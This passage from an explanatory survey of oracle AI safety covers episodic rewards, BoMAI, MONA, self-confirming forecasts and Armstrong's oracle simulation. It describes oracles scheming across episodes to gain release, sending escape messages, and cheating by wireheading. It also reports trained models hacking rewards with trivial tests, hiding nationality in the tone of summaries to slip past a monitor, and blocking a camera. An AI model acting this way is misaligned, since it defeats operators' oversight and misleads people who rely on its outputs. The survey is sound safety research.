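Everything so far assumes that the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this assumption crucial. An oracle that also cares about later rewards might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

For example, suppose the operators plan to ask a hundred yes/no questions, and the oracle can earn 0.9 on each by answering honestly, or 90 in total. Suppose also that a pattern in the first ten answers, unrelated to the truth, would lead the operators to release the oracle. Following the pattern earns only 0.5 on each of those ten questions, but once released the oracle gets the full reward of 1 on each of the remaining ninety, for a total of 95. An oracle that adds up its rewards over all hundred questions therefore follows the pattern. An episodic oracle compares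 0.9 with 0.5 on the first question and answers honestly. The operators would not find the pattern by vetting their list of allowed answers, because it contains only "yes" and "no".

Shutting down or resetting the machine after each answer does not by itself make the oracle episodic. A reset can erase its memory but still leave it wanting later copies of itself to do well. If the copies reason alike, each could work out its part of a shared plan without remembering the others.

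An episode can also be very long. One contest entry asked which of several companies should run a country's prisons, with a reward based on how often, and how harmfully, prisoners reoffended. The operators would release prisoners over four years and calculate the reward after eight. The episode has to be this long because a company could make its figures look good for a few months without helping the prisoners. An episodic oracle answering this question would have no interest in what happens after the reward arrives, but it would still have a stake in the eight years of events before then.

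A reader raised an objection with Armstrong in a discussion of the counterfactual oracle, which relies on the same assumption. The reader described an oracle that ignores its questions and gives the same escape message every time, knowing that somebody will eventually read it and let the oracle out. Armstrong answered that an oracle with an episodic reward doesn't care what happens eventually. The reader asked whether that was just assuming that the AI would play nice. Armstrong replied that the designers choose the oracle's reward function, so they can in theory make the reward episodic, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

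Within the toy model this is a complete answer, because the oracle is by definition an agent that maximises whatever function its designers write, and a function that counts only one episode is easy to write. The difficulty arises when a system acquires its aims through training. Its designers choose the reward, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. But a system that scores well may not aim for reward, and if it does, it may also aim for reward beyond the current episode.

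Christiano made a general version of this point in the discussion under *Contest*, as part of a critique for which Armstrong gave him $50 of the prize money. He objected to arguments that a model trying to get a high reward will have some property because having it is the best way to get a high reward. He wanted an argument that a model with the property exists and that training will find it. For the episodic oracle, this means that the designers have to show both that scheming across episodes earns nothing under their reward and that their training method produces a system that doesn't do it.

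The entrant evhub, whose idea Christiano was criticising, gave an example of the difference. He wanted to stop the system from coordinating its answers to several related questions, so he proposed subtracting from each answer's score the average score of the others. The total would then always be zero, and coordination could not raise it. But he noticed that the subtracted number did not depend on the answer being scored. Designers usually train such systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a system's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Subtracting a constant leaves that direction unchanged. The new reward would have changed the incentives of an agent that reasoned about it, but training with it would have produced the same system.

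He also imagined two systems, one that cares only about its own reward and another that cares equally about the rewards of its copies. They would behave almost identically on ordinary training questions, so testers who watched only their behaviour could hardly tell them apart. Training would favour the first system only if it included situations where helping a copy meant giving up some reward now. Even then, a sufficiently clever system of the second kind might recognise those situations as training and act like the first.

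### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical episodic agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero.

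BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all the rewards are final. Gaining power outside the room therefore cannot increase the reward, even if the agent knows how to do it. The agent can print whole passages of text, so its safety does not depend on restricting it to a short list of answers.

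Cohen and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it might be wrong about where its reward comes from. It could believe that its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both beliefs fit the evidence perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would later change the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring diagram of an agent's incentives does not guarantee reassuring behaviour, which is close to Christiano's point.

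The solution is to make BoMAI prefer world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. It starts with a large set of candidate models and gives each an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, other things being equal. The models can use unlimited memory between episodes. A model that has to keep track of the outside world during an episode should therefore end up with less weight than one that tracks only the room and updates the rest of the world afterwards.

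The main safety theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the candidate models that BoMAI considers must include the true models of the world and of its human mentor. Second, any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could raise its reward by influencing the outside world must need more memory during an episode than the true world model does. Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI uses only "benign" models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In a benign model, the current episode's rewards do not depend on anything that the agent's actions cause outside the room.

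The proof starts from the fact that BoMAI's chosen model becomes accurate with enough experience. If β is small enough, the chosen model also eventually needs no more memory than the true one, with high probability. The second assumption implies that an accurate model that is not benign would need more memory than the true one, so BoMAI cannot keep choosing such a model. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its human mentor would.

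The theorem's main weakness, for someone deciding whether to switch on such a machine, is that it guarantees safety only "eventually". It gives no date after which the agent is safe, and a superintelligence might need only one bad episode to do serious harm. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still has only informal arguments about this early period. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. Nobody could run BoMAI anyway, because it would have to simulate the whole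 world many times over.

The theorem also answers only part of Christiano's challenge. It shows which world model the learning process will settle on, rather than assuming that the agent will learn the right one. But BoMAI is defined to care about only one episode, so the proof doesn't show that training would produce that limited concern in a system that learns its aims.

A low-bandwidth oracle cannot simply use BoMAI's sealed room either. BoMAI's rewards are final before anything it says can affect the outside world, but an oracle that picks stocks is rewarded after a week of trading. BoMAI's operators would have to judge its answer inside the room, which gives it a reason to be convincing, and it will be correct only to the extent that they can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones.

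### Training a system to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) provide more practical evidence in *MONA*. They tested a way of training language models and simpler agents so that they don't learn to set up later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase the sum of its present and future rewards, so an action that earns little now can become more common because it leads to a large reward later. Systems learn to plan this way, but they can also learn multi-step "reward hacks", plans that score well without doing what the designers wanted.

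MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains the system on each step's reward alone and ignores the rewards it earns later. A step in MONA thus corresponds to an episode for the oracle. To keep the system from being too short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer has to judge this without seeing how things turn out.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

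In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code, then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid and correct tests, and another for the share of the tests that its code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

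The loan task is closer to the harmless-looking answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke worried about. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

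The model with ordinary training learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary mentioned her very low ratio of debt to income. When an otherwise identical application described her as English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never objected to either kind of summary. But when the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate, so it must have been using the nationalities. The swap made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

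The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. Pushing a box in earned a reward of 1, and the episode ended when the camera saw it. The agent could earn the reward twice if it first blocked the camera with a box, because the episode then continued. An agent that looked only one step ahead, with the overseer's guidance, did the task as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

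These experiments partly provide the kind of argument Christiano wanted, because they show what the models learned as well as what the reward favoured. Farquhar and colleagues checked that the programming models tried multi-step hacks under both methods, and only ordinary training reinforced those hacks. But the language models had only two steps in which to carry out a hack, and the researchers had prompted the programming model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In one run of the loan task, they also accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, what it learned depended on its earlier habits as well as the reward.

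Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA only removes the incentive to plan across steps and does not guarantee that a system won't do so. A model might have picked up a long-term aim another way, for example as part of a character its developers gave it. Their experiments do not test whether myopic training would remove such an aim. MONA also does nothing about harm within a single step, so they recommend making each step too small for the system to do unacceptable harm. For an oracle, this again means keeping the list of possible answers short.

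Another result bears directly on the stock and funding examples. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with an actual outcome by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and rewarding the summary according to the resulting decision. The hidden signals came back, because a summary that steered the frozen model towards the right decision now earned a higher reward. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer and never on what it leads to.

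The low-bandwidth oracle breaks this rule on purpose. Its operators wait for a week of trading or a year of research, then reward it according to what happened. They could instead ask a panel of experts, before funding anything, whether the oracle had chosen well. That would remove its reason to influence the year's events, but it would also remove its reason to be more accurate than the panel. To learn something the experts don't already believe, the operators have to reward the outcome, which gives even a perfectly episodic oracle a reason to make its answer come true.

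## Checking whether the answer changes the outcome

A low-bandwidth oracle's operators read its answer and act on it before they calculate its reward. If the oracle names a stock and investors rush to buy it, the price rises, and the oracle earns its reward for picking a winner. Such an answer is self-confirming, meaning it comes true, or closer to true, because the oracle gave it.

### When naming an answer makes it the best one

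Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on whether anyone knows the answer. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", where the oracle's answer may change what happens but does not change which answer is best. In symbols, a question is top answer preserving if

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′))

Here E means the expected value, ∅ is the blank answer, and "argmax" means the answer *o*′ on the list *L* that maximizes the expression after it. The left side picks the answer that would earn the most in a world where the oracle says nothing. The right side picks the answer that would earn the most if the oracle gave it and people reacted.

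Suppose the list contains a large bank, a supermarket chain and a small mining company, and the reward is the percentage by which the named stock rises in a week.

| Stock | Gain if the oracle says nothing | Gain if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 5% | 6% |
| Supermarket chain | 3% | 5% |
| Mining company | 2% | 12% |

If the oracle says nothing, the bank does best, so the left side of the equation gives the bank. But the oracle earns 12 for naming the mining company and only 6 for naming the bank, so the right side gives the mining company. The question is therefore not top answer preserving. The oracle names the stock that would otherwise have come last, and anyone who checks at the end of the week will find that the oracle was right.

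The rank-based reward from the stock example in the previous section would not reliably prevent this. Whether the oracle names the bank or the mining company, the company it names comes first, so either answer earns the full reward. If prices also move at random, the mining company's seven-point lead is safer than the bank's three-point lead, so the oracle again prefers the mining company unless that company's price is much more erratic than the bank's.

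A boost from being named does no harm if every stock would get the same one. If it added four points to each, the bank would still win. Here it adds ten points to the mining company and only one to the bank, and the difference of nine exceeds the bank's original lead of three. The operators therefore need to know how unevenly being named would affect the items on the list. In one of Armstrong's sample entries for *Contest*, the oracle picks from a thousand companies and the programmer invests discreetly in its choice. Investing discreetly shrinks all the boosts, but a list that long probably includes a few stocks that even a small purchase would move.

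By contrast, if the operators ask which of three comets will pass closest to the Earth next year, no one's reaction to the answer can affect which one does. Each answer earns the same reward whether or not the oracle gives it, so the two sides of the equation must be equal, and the oracle can earn a high reward only by answering correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because its answer then determines the outcome more than it describes it.

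### When the operators want the answer to matter

The definition suits forecasts better than recommendations. If a foundation asks which project to fund and the oracle gives no answer, the foundation may fund none of them. Every project then fails, so the left side of the equation has no single best answer. The foundation wants the oracle's choice to affect what happens, so it matters whether the reward measures that effect properly.

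In the "Consequentialist" entry in *Contest*, judges reward the oracle for the consequences of the plan it picks. In the commenter's example, a hostile AI would set the reward to the maximum, so the oracle has a reason to pass over the one plan that would stop that AI.

Suppose, for example, that the judges would give a reward of 0.9 to the plan that stops the hostile AI. Under the best alternative plan, the AI takes over with probability *q* and sets the reward to 1, and otherwise the judges give 0.6. The alternative has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4*q*. When *q* is above 0.75, this is greater than 0.9, so the oracle recommends the alternative even though a takeover is likely. When *q* is below 0.75, it recommends the plan that stops the AI.

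This can happen without the oracle escaping or communicating with the hostile AI. The commenter called the problem a milder version of one that affects oracles with long answers, whose predictions might include text that a future hostile AI wrote to bring itself into existence. An oracle that picks from a short list cannot pass on such text, but it can still fail to choose the one helpful plan.

### Scoring a forecast that affects what it predicts

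Operators who want probabilities usually reward a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true belief, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. A common one is the quadratic rule. For a yes/no event, it amounts to a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, where *p* is the reported probability. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is:

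*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures how inaccurate the report is, and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who cannot affect *q* can reduce only the inaccuracy, so honesty is best, but one who can affect *q* may accept some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable.

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a concert will sell out. If it says 80 percent, the true chance is 80 percent, so that forecast is self-confirming. Raising the forecast by ten points persuades enough people to buy tickets that the true chance rises by two points, so if the oracle says 90 percent, the true chance is 82 percent. The honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.160 and the exaggerated one 0.154, so the oracle exaggerates.

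*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing the scoring rule does not remove this problem in general. The paper writes *f*(*p*) for the probabilities that result from publishing the forecast *p*. A forecast is self-confirming, or a "fixed point", if *f*(*p*) = *p*. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, there are situations with exactly one self-confirming forecast where a different forecast scores higher. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the concert example.

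They also show that such situations are typical. If *f* is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Under the quadratic rule, slightly exaggerating a self-confirming forecast adds a penalty for inaccuracy proportional to the square of the exaggeration, but the gain from predictability is proportional to the exaggeration itself. The gain is therefore larger when the exaggeration is small enough. A self-confirming forecast can score best only by coincidence, for example when the event has a 50% chance.

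Oesterheld and colleagues then limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be:

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ *L*_f × *L*_G / *γ*

The left side is the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. *L*_f is the most those probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. *L*_G measures how much more an honest forecaster can score when the outcome is more predictable, and *γ* measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. For a yes/no question under the quadratic rule, the reported probability can be wrong by at most half of *L*_f. In the concert example, *L*_f is 0.2, so the limit is ten percentage points, and the oracle was wrong by eight.

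### A forecast that causes a bank run

A small error may matter less than which outcome the oracle brings about. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports a probability *p*, the probability of a run becomes:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

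Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-confirming. Putting this function into the quadratic penalty gives the following results:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one 94.6 percent likely. A forecast of 10 percent would have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived. The forecast of a certain run scores higher only because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary week.

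To see how large such errors usually are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear functions from forecasts to resulting probabilities, with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast for each under the quadratic rule. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, roughly the error from moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs it was above 0.138. Large errors are therefore easy to produce, but the functions were not based on measurements of real readers, so we cannot infer from these results how inaccurate an actual oracle would be.

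For yes/no questions, the designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing a suitable scoring rule, if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule must make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even when the rule works, it leads the oracle to favour either the highest or the lowest of several self-confirming forecasts, so an accurate oracle might still choose the forecast that causes the panic.

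A different way of choosing forecasts avoids this preference. The forecaster holds the current probabilities fixed, reports them, sees how people respond, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the process settles on a self-confirming forecast. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 50 percent gradually moves down to 10, while one that starts at 70 moves up to 90. Both end up reporting honestly, and neither is trying to cause a run, but the initial guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

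*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, discusses whether a trained system would choose forecasts in this safer way. If the training data come from the past, the system's forecasts never affected the outcomes, so a system that reports its beliefs scores the same as one that maximises its expected score. The two differ only once people read the forecasts. If "80 percent A, 20 percent B" and "30 percent A, 70 percent B" are both self-confirming, the score-maximiser picks the first because it makes the outcome more predictable, while the truthful reporter has no preference. Rubi and Johannes think training might favour truthful reporting because it takes less calculation. But they know of no training method that would make an oracle ignore its own influence, and the oracle in the toy model is a score-maximiser by definition.

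### Setting predictors against each other

Some questions have no self-confirming answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. Predicting 90 percent triggers the care, which lowers the chance to 20 percent, while predicting 20 percent prevents the care, which leaves the chance at 90 percent. The best-scoring prediction is 70 percent, which is just low enough to withhold the care, so most of these patients die.

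The hospital could instead ask for two conditional predictions, one for each treatment, and choose the treatment with the better forecast. The predictor then has an incentive to give a false forecast for one treatment so that the hospital chooses the other. If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital gives the extra care, and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.16. If the predictor instead predicts that 95 percent would die with extra care and 90 percent without, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected penalty is only 0.09. Nobody tests the false prediction, because the hospital does not give the extra care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes and actions alike can prevent this in general with a single predictor.

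Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others, so the resulting scores always add up to zero. A predictor that steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome also makes the others' predictions more accurate, so it gains nothing from the change. It can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

When the predictors disagree, the hospital in the main version takes the most favourable prediction for each treatment and then chooses the treatment that looks best. Suppose one predictor says that 95 percent would die with extra care, while its rival honestly says 20 percent. The hospital uses the rival's prediction and gives the care, and the liar ends up about 0.56 behind. If both predictors lie, they both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad treatment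 also fails, because the hospital then tries it and an honest rival scores higher.

Hudson's main theorem is about equilibria, in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. With two or more predictors and this decision rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth. Predictions about the chosen action are honest, but those about the other actions may still be somewhat wrong. Another theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this for all preferences, so designers have to build the incentive deliberately.

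The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every action. It also assumes that the decision-maker follows the rule when the predictions conflict, even though this means ignoring the less favourable ones. The list of actions must also be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence which dish they order.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best. The training deliberately encouraged manipulation by letting the predictors learn from their effect on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the predictors became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose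 at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results continued to improve, including when the two competing predictions differed slightly. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

This is encouraging evidence that the mechanism works in training as well as in theory. The zero-sum reward that an entrant proposed in *Contest* would have had no effect on gradient descent, because the subtracted scores did not depend on the answer. In Hudson's experiment the subtracted scores do depend on the answer, because each prediction affects which action the decision-maker takes and therefore how the rival scores. But the experiment used toy networks in an invented world, and Hudson says that predictors with different information still need more theoretical work.

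Competition would not help with the hostile AI from the contest either. If that AI took over the rewards, it could give every predictor the maximum, and the scores would no longer add up to zero. The scheme also takes more bandwidth than a yes/no answer. Two predictors that each give two probabilities in whole percentages can produce about 104 million combinations of answers, or nearly 27 bits. The hospital could have a simple program apply the decision rule and reveal only the chosen treatment, which would cut what the staff read to one bit.

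### How much a short list helps

A short list of allowed answers limits which outcomes the oracle can promote. Rubi and Johannes worry that the most predictable worlds may be ones where humans are dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. An oracle that writes freely might find a forecast that leads to such a world. An oracle that can only name a bank, a supermarket chain or a mining company can choose among only three outcomes, and its operators can consider each in advance.

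The operators can also remove the items that are easiest to influence. If they take the mining company off the list, the oracle earns 6 for naming the bank and 5 for naming the supermarket chain, so it names the bank, which is also the right answer. For this, the operators only need to know which stocks react strongly to publicity, which is much easier than knowing which will do best.

The newspaper could likewise permit only "10 percent" and "60 percent" as forecasts of a bank run. Its AI would then choose 10 percent, which is true and harmless. But if the bank were about to fail, the newspaper could not say so. Removing dangerous forecasts also removes warnings, so the operators have to decide whether they need the protection or the warnings more before they know what the oracle would have said.

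Shortening the list does not change the oracle's incentive. The oracle still picks the remaining answer that will score highest after people react to it, so even a list of two can produce a self-confirming answer if publicity helps one item much more than the other. Removing the incentive requires a different reward, such as the counterfactual oracle's, which scores only answers that nobody reads.

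## A simulation of narrow, wide and counterfactual oracles

Armstrong compared the low-bandwidth and counterfactual designs in a small simulation, alongside two designs that fail. All four oracles forecast a number that depended partly on the forecast, and each settled on a different answer.

### The forecasting game

On each turn the oracle predicts a number *x* between −5 and 5, and the world then produces an outcome *y*. The oracle tries to minimise its loss, (*x* − *y*)². The outcome depends on the current prediction but not on earlier ones, and its average, *f*(*x*), is:

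- 2*x* + 2 if *x* is −1 or less
- *x* + 1 if *x* is between −1 and 1
- −*x*²/2 + 19*x*/6 − 2/3 if *x* is 1 or more

Individual outcomes scatter around this average with a standard deviation *g*(*x*). This is zero for predictions of −2.5 or less, 1 for predictions above −2.5 and up to 1, and equal to *x* for higher predictions. Low predictions therefore lead to perfectly regular outcomes and high ones to erratic outcomes. The expected loss is:

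(*x* − *f*(*x*))² + *g*(*x*)²

As with the quadratic penalty in the previous section, the two terms measure inaccuracy and unpredictability.

Armstrong made one exception to these formulas. If the oracle's prediction falls in a tiny region around 2.5, it gets a perfect score by hacking the set-up or tricking a human, which is known as wireheading. He kept the region tiny because he thought such outputs would be rare. Without wireheading, a prediction of 2.5 would have an expected loss of 8.9, and no oracle trying to minimise its loss would choose it.

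| Prediction | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −4 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2.5 (cheat) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 5 | 30.4 |

Apart from the cheat, only −2 and 4 are self-confirming. The lowest loss without cheating is at −2.5, although the outcome is then always −3. Minimising loss therefore favours a prediction that is always wrong by half a unit over one that matches the average of a varying outcome.

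### An oracle that ignores its own influence

Armstrong's "deluded" oracle ignores the effect of its predictions on the outcomes. It starts with a random prediction and then predicts the average of all the outcomes it has seen. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. In 69.3 percent of the runs it settled on 4, which has a loss of 16. In the other 30.7 percent it got stuck at −5, the lowest prediction allowed, with a loss of 9. Without that limit, its predictions would have kept falling forever.

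The starting point largely explains this split. If the oracle predicts −3, the outcome is −4, which pulls its next predictions lower and lower until they reach the limit. When the prediction is between −2 and 4, the average outcome is higher than the prediction. 30% of the possible starting points are below −2, which is close to the share of runs that ended at −5, although early random variation could move a run across −2.

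The oracle's loss was lower in its early turns than after it had settled, so experience made its forecasts worse. The same can happen to any forecaster that keeps updating on data its forecasts have influenced. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies systems that people repeatedly retrain in this way, and shows that they settle if the world responds weakly enough to each new version. In Armstrong's game, a small change in a prediction near −2 changes the average outcome by twice as much, so the oracle drifts away from −2. Near 4, the outcome changes by less than the prediction does, and in the opposite direction, so the oracle stays there. But 4 is a poor prediction, with 64 times the loss of −2.5, where the deluded oracle never settles.

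### Eleven answers and a hundred and one

The other oracles in the simulation that learn from published predictions do take their influence into account. The low-bandwidth oracle can predict only the eleven whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them one after another for the first 1,000 turns, about 91 times each, and then repeats the one with the lowest average loss for the remaining 9,000.

In 1,000 runs, the oracle chose −2 in 50.3 percent and −3 in 49.7 percent. Both predictions have an expected loss of 1. A prediction of −3 always leads to an outcome of −4, so its loss is exactly 1 every time. A prediction of −2 is right on average, but the outcomes vary, so its average loss in the trial period could be slightly above or below 1. The oracle chose −2 when that average was below 1. In nearly half the runs, it chose −3 and went on to make that false prediction 9,000 times.

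The high-bandwidth oracle works the same way but can predict any of the 101 values from −5.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. It finds −2.5, which has a loss of 0.25, and 2.5, which has a loss of zero. After the trial period, it always cheats.

### Why the short list was safe

The narrow oracle was safe because it could give only whole numbers, which ruled out the cheat, 2.5. Its lower bandwidth (3.5 bits for 11 answers, against 6.7 bits for the wide oracle's 101) did not by itself make it safe. If Armstrong had let it choose from −2.5, −2, −1.5 and so on up to 2.5, it would still have had 11 answers, but it would have found the cheat. An oracle that could give any of the 101 answers except 2.5 would have had 6.6 bits and been safe. It would also have done better than the narrow oracle, because it could have chosen −2.5.

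A short list is useful when the operators don't know which answers are dangerous. If one of the 101 answers is a cheat and they pick eleven at random, their list has an 11/101 chance of including it, or about 11 percent. This equals the bound *mp* from the discussion of permitted lists, because each random answer has a 1/101 chance of being the cheat and the oracle always finds the cheat if it is on the list. A list of two would include it about 2 percent of the time. If five of the 101 answers were cheats, a random list of eleven would include at least one about 45 percent of the time, so even a short list gives little protection when bad answers are common.

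Making the oracle narrow keeps it safe but somewhat reduces its accuracy, since its loss is 1 and the best legitimate loss is 0.25. However, the loss doesn't exactly measure how useful the oracle is. Someone who reads "−2" gets a forecast that is correct on average, while someone who reads "−2.5" gets one that is always half a unit too high. If the narrow oracle chooses −2, its reader may be better off despite the higher loss.

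The simulation also makes cheating look less serious than it would be with a real oracle. The high-bandwidth oracle learns about the cheat by trying it about ten times, and the game continues normally after each attempt. If 2.5 stood for a message that got the oracle released, the first attempt would end the experiment. Operators could let a real oracle learn by trial and error only if they had already checked every answer it might try, which is easier for eleven answers than for 101.

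### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

Armstrong's fourth oracle can predict any number in the range, but it learns only from answers that nobody sees. Each turn has a one-in-ten chance of an "erasure", when the world receives a prediction of zero whatever the oracle predicted. On the other turns, the world receives the oracle's prediction. The oracle's objective is to predict the outcomes of the erased turns.

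These outcomes average *f*(0), which is 1, so the oracle's expected loss on an erased turn is (*x* − 1)² + 1. The final 1 comes from random variation, which the oracle cannot reduce. Armstrong leaves it out and reports that the loss falls to zero. The oracle quickly settles on a prediction of 1 by averaging past outcomes, as the deluded oracle does, but it counts only erased turns. Its predictions have no influence on those turns, so ignoring that influence is no longer a mistake. The oracle also gains nothing from the cheat, which works only when a prediction of 2.5 is released to the world.

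But when people do read its prediction of 1, the average outcome is 2. The table compares the four oracles' answers with what happens when people read them.

| Oracle | Final answer | Average outcome when read | Average squared error when read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | 4 or −5 | 4 or −8 | 16 or 9 |
| Eleven answers | −2 or −3 | −2 or −4 | 1 |
| 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

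By this measure, the counterfactual oracle does worse than the narrow one, but it was asked what would happen if its answer were replaced by zero, and it predicted that correctly.

### Why escape no longer pays

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the counterfactual oracle, an episode goes as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer *o*.
2. A random event, *E*, decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare.
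3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens in the world and gives the oracle a reward for its accuracy.

In the original escape model, the oracle chose the escaping answer *e* because it earned the highest reward. Here *e* earns nothing, because if people read it, the oracle has already received its reward of zero, and if they don't, it can't persuade them. The oracle may still know a message that would get it released, but sending it would only reduce its chance of a good score if the answer is erased.

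To make honesty the best policy, the operators need a proper scoring rule. Suppose *F* is the quantity they want to know, such as a share price in three months, and *g* is now any smooth, strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the rule:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

The right side is the height at *F* of the tangent line to the graph of *g* at *o*. If μ is the average value of *F* when nobody reads the answer, the expected score is the height of that line at μ. A strictly convex graph lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so this height is greatest when the line touches the graph at μ. The oracle therefore does best by answering μ. If *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is *F*² − (*F* − *o*)², which is the squared error subtracted from a term the oracle cannot influence.

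The full reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Making erasures rarer does not change which answer is best, because it lowers the expected reward for every answer in the same proportion. So the operators could in theory read 999 of every 1,000 answers and still get honest ones.

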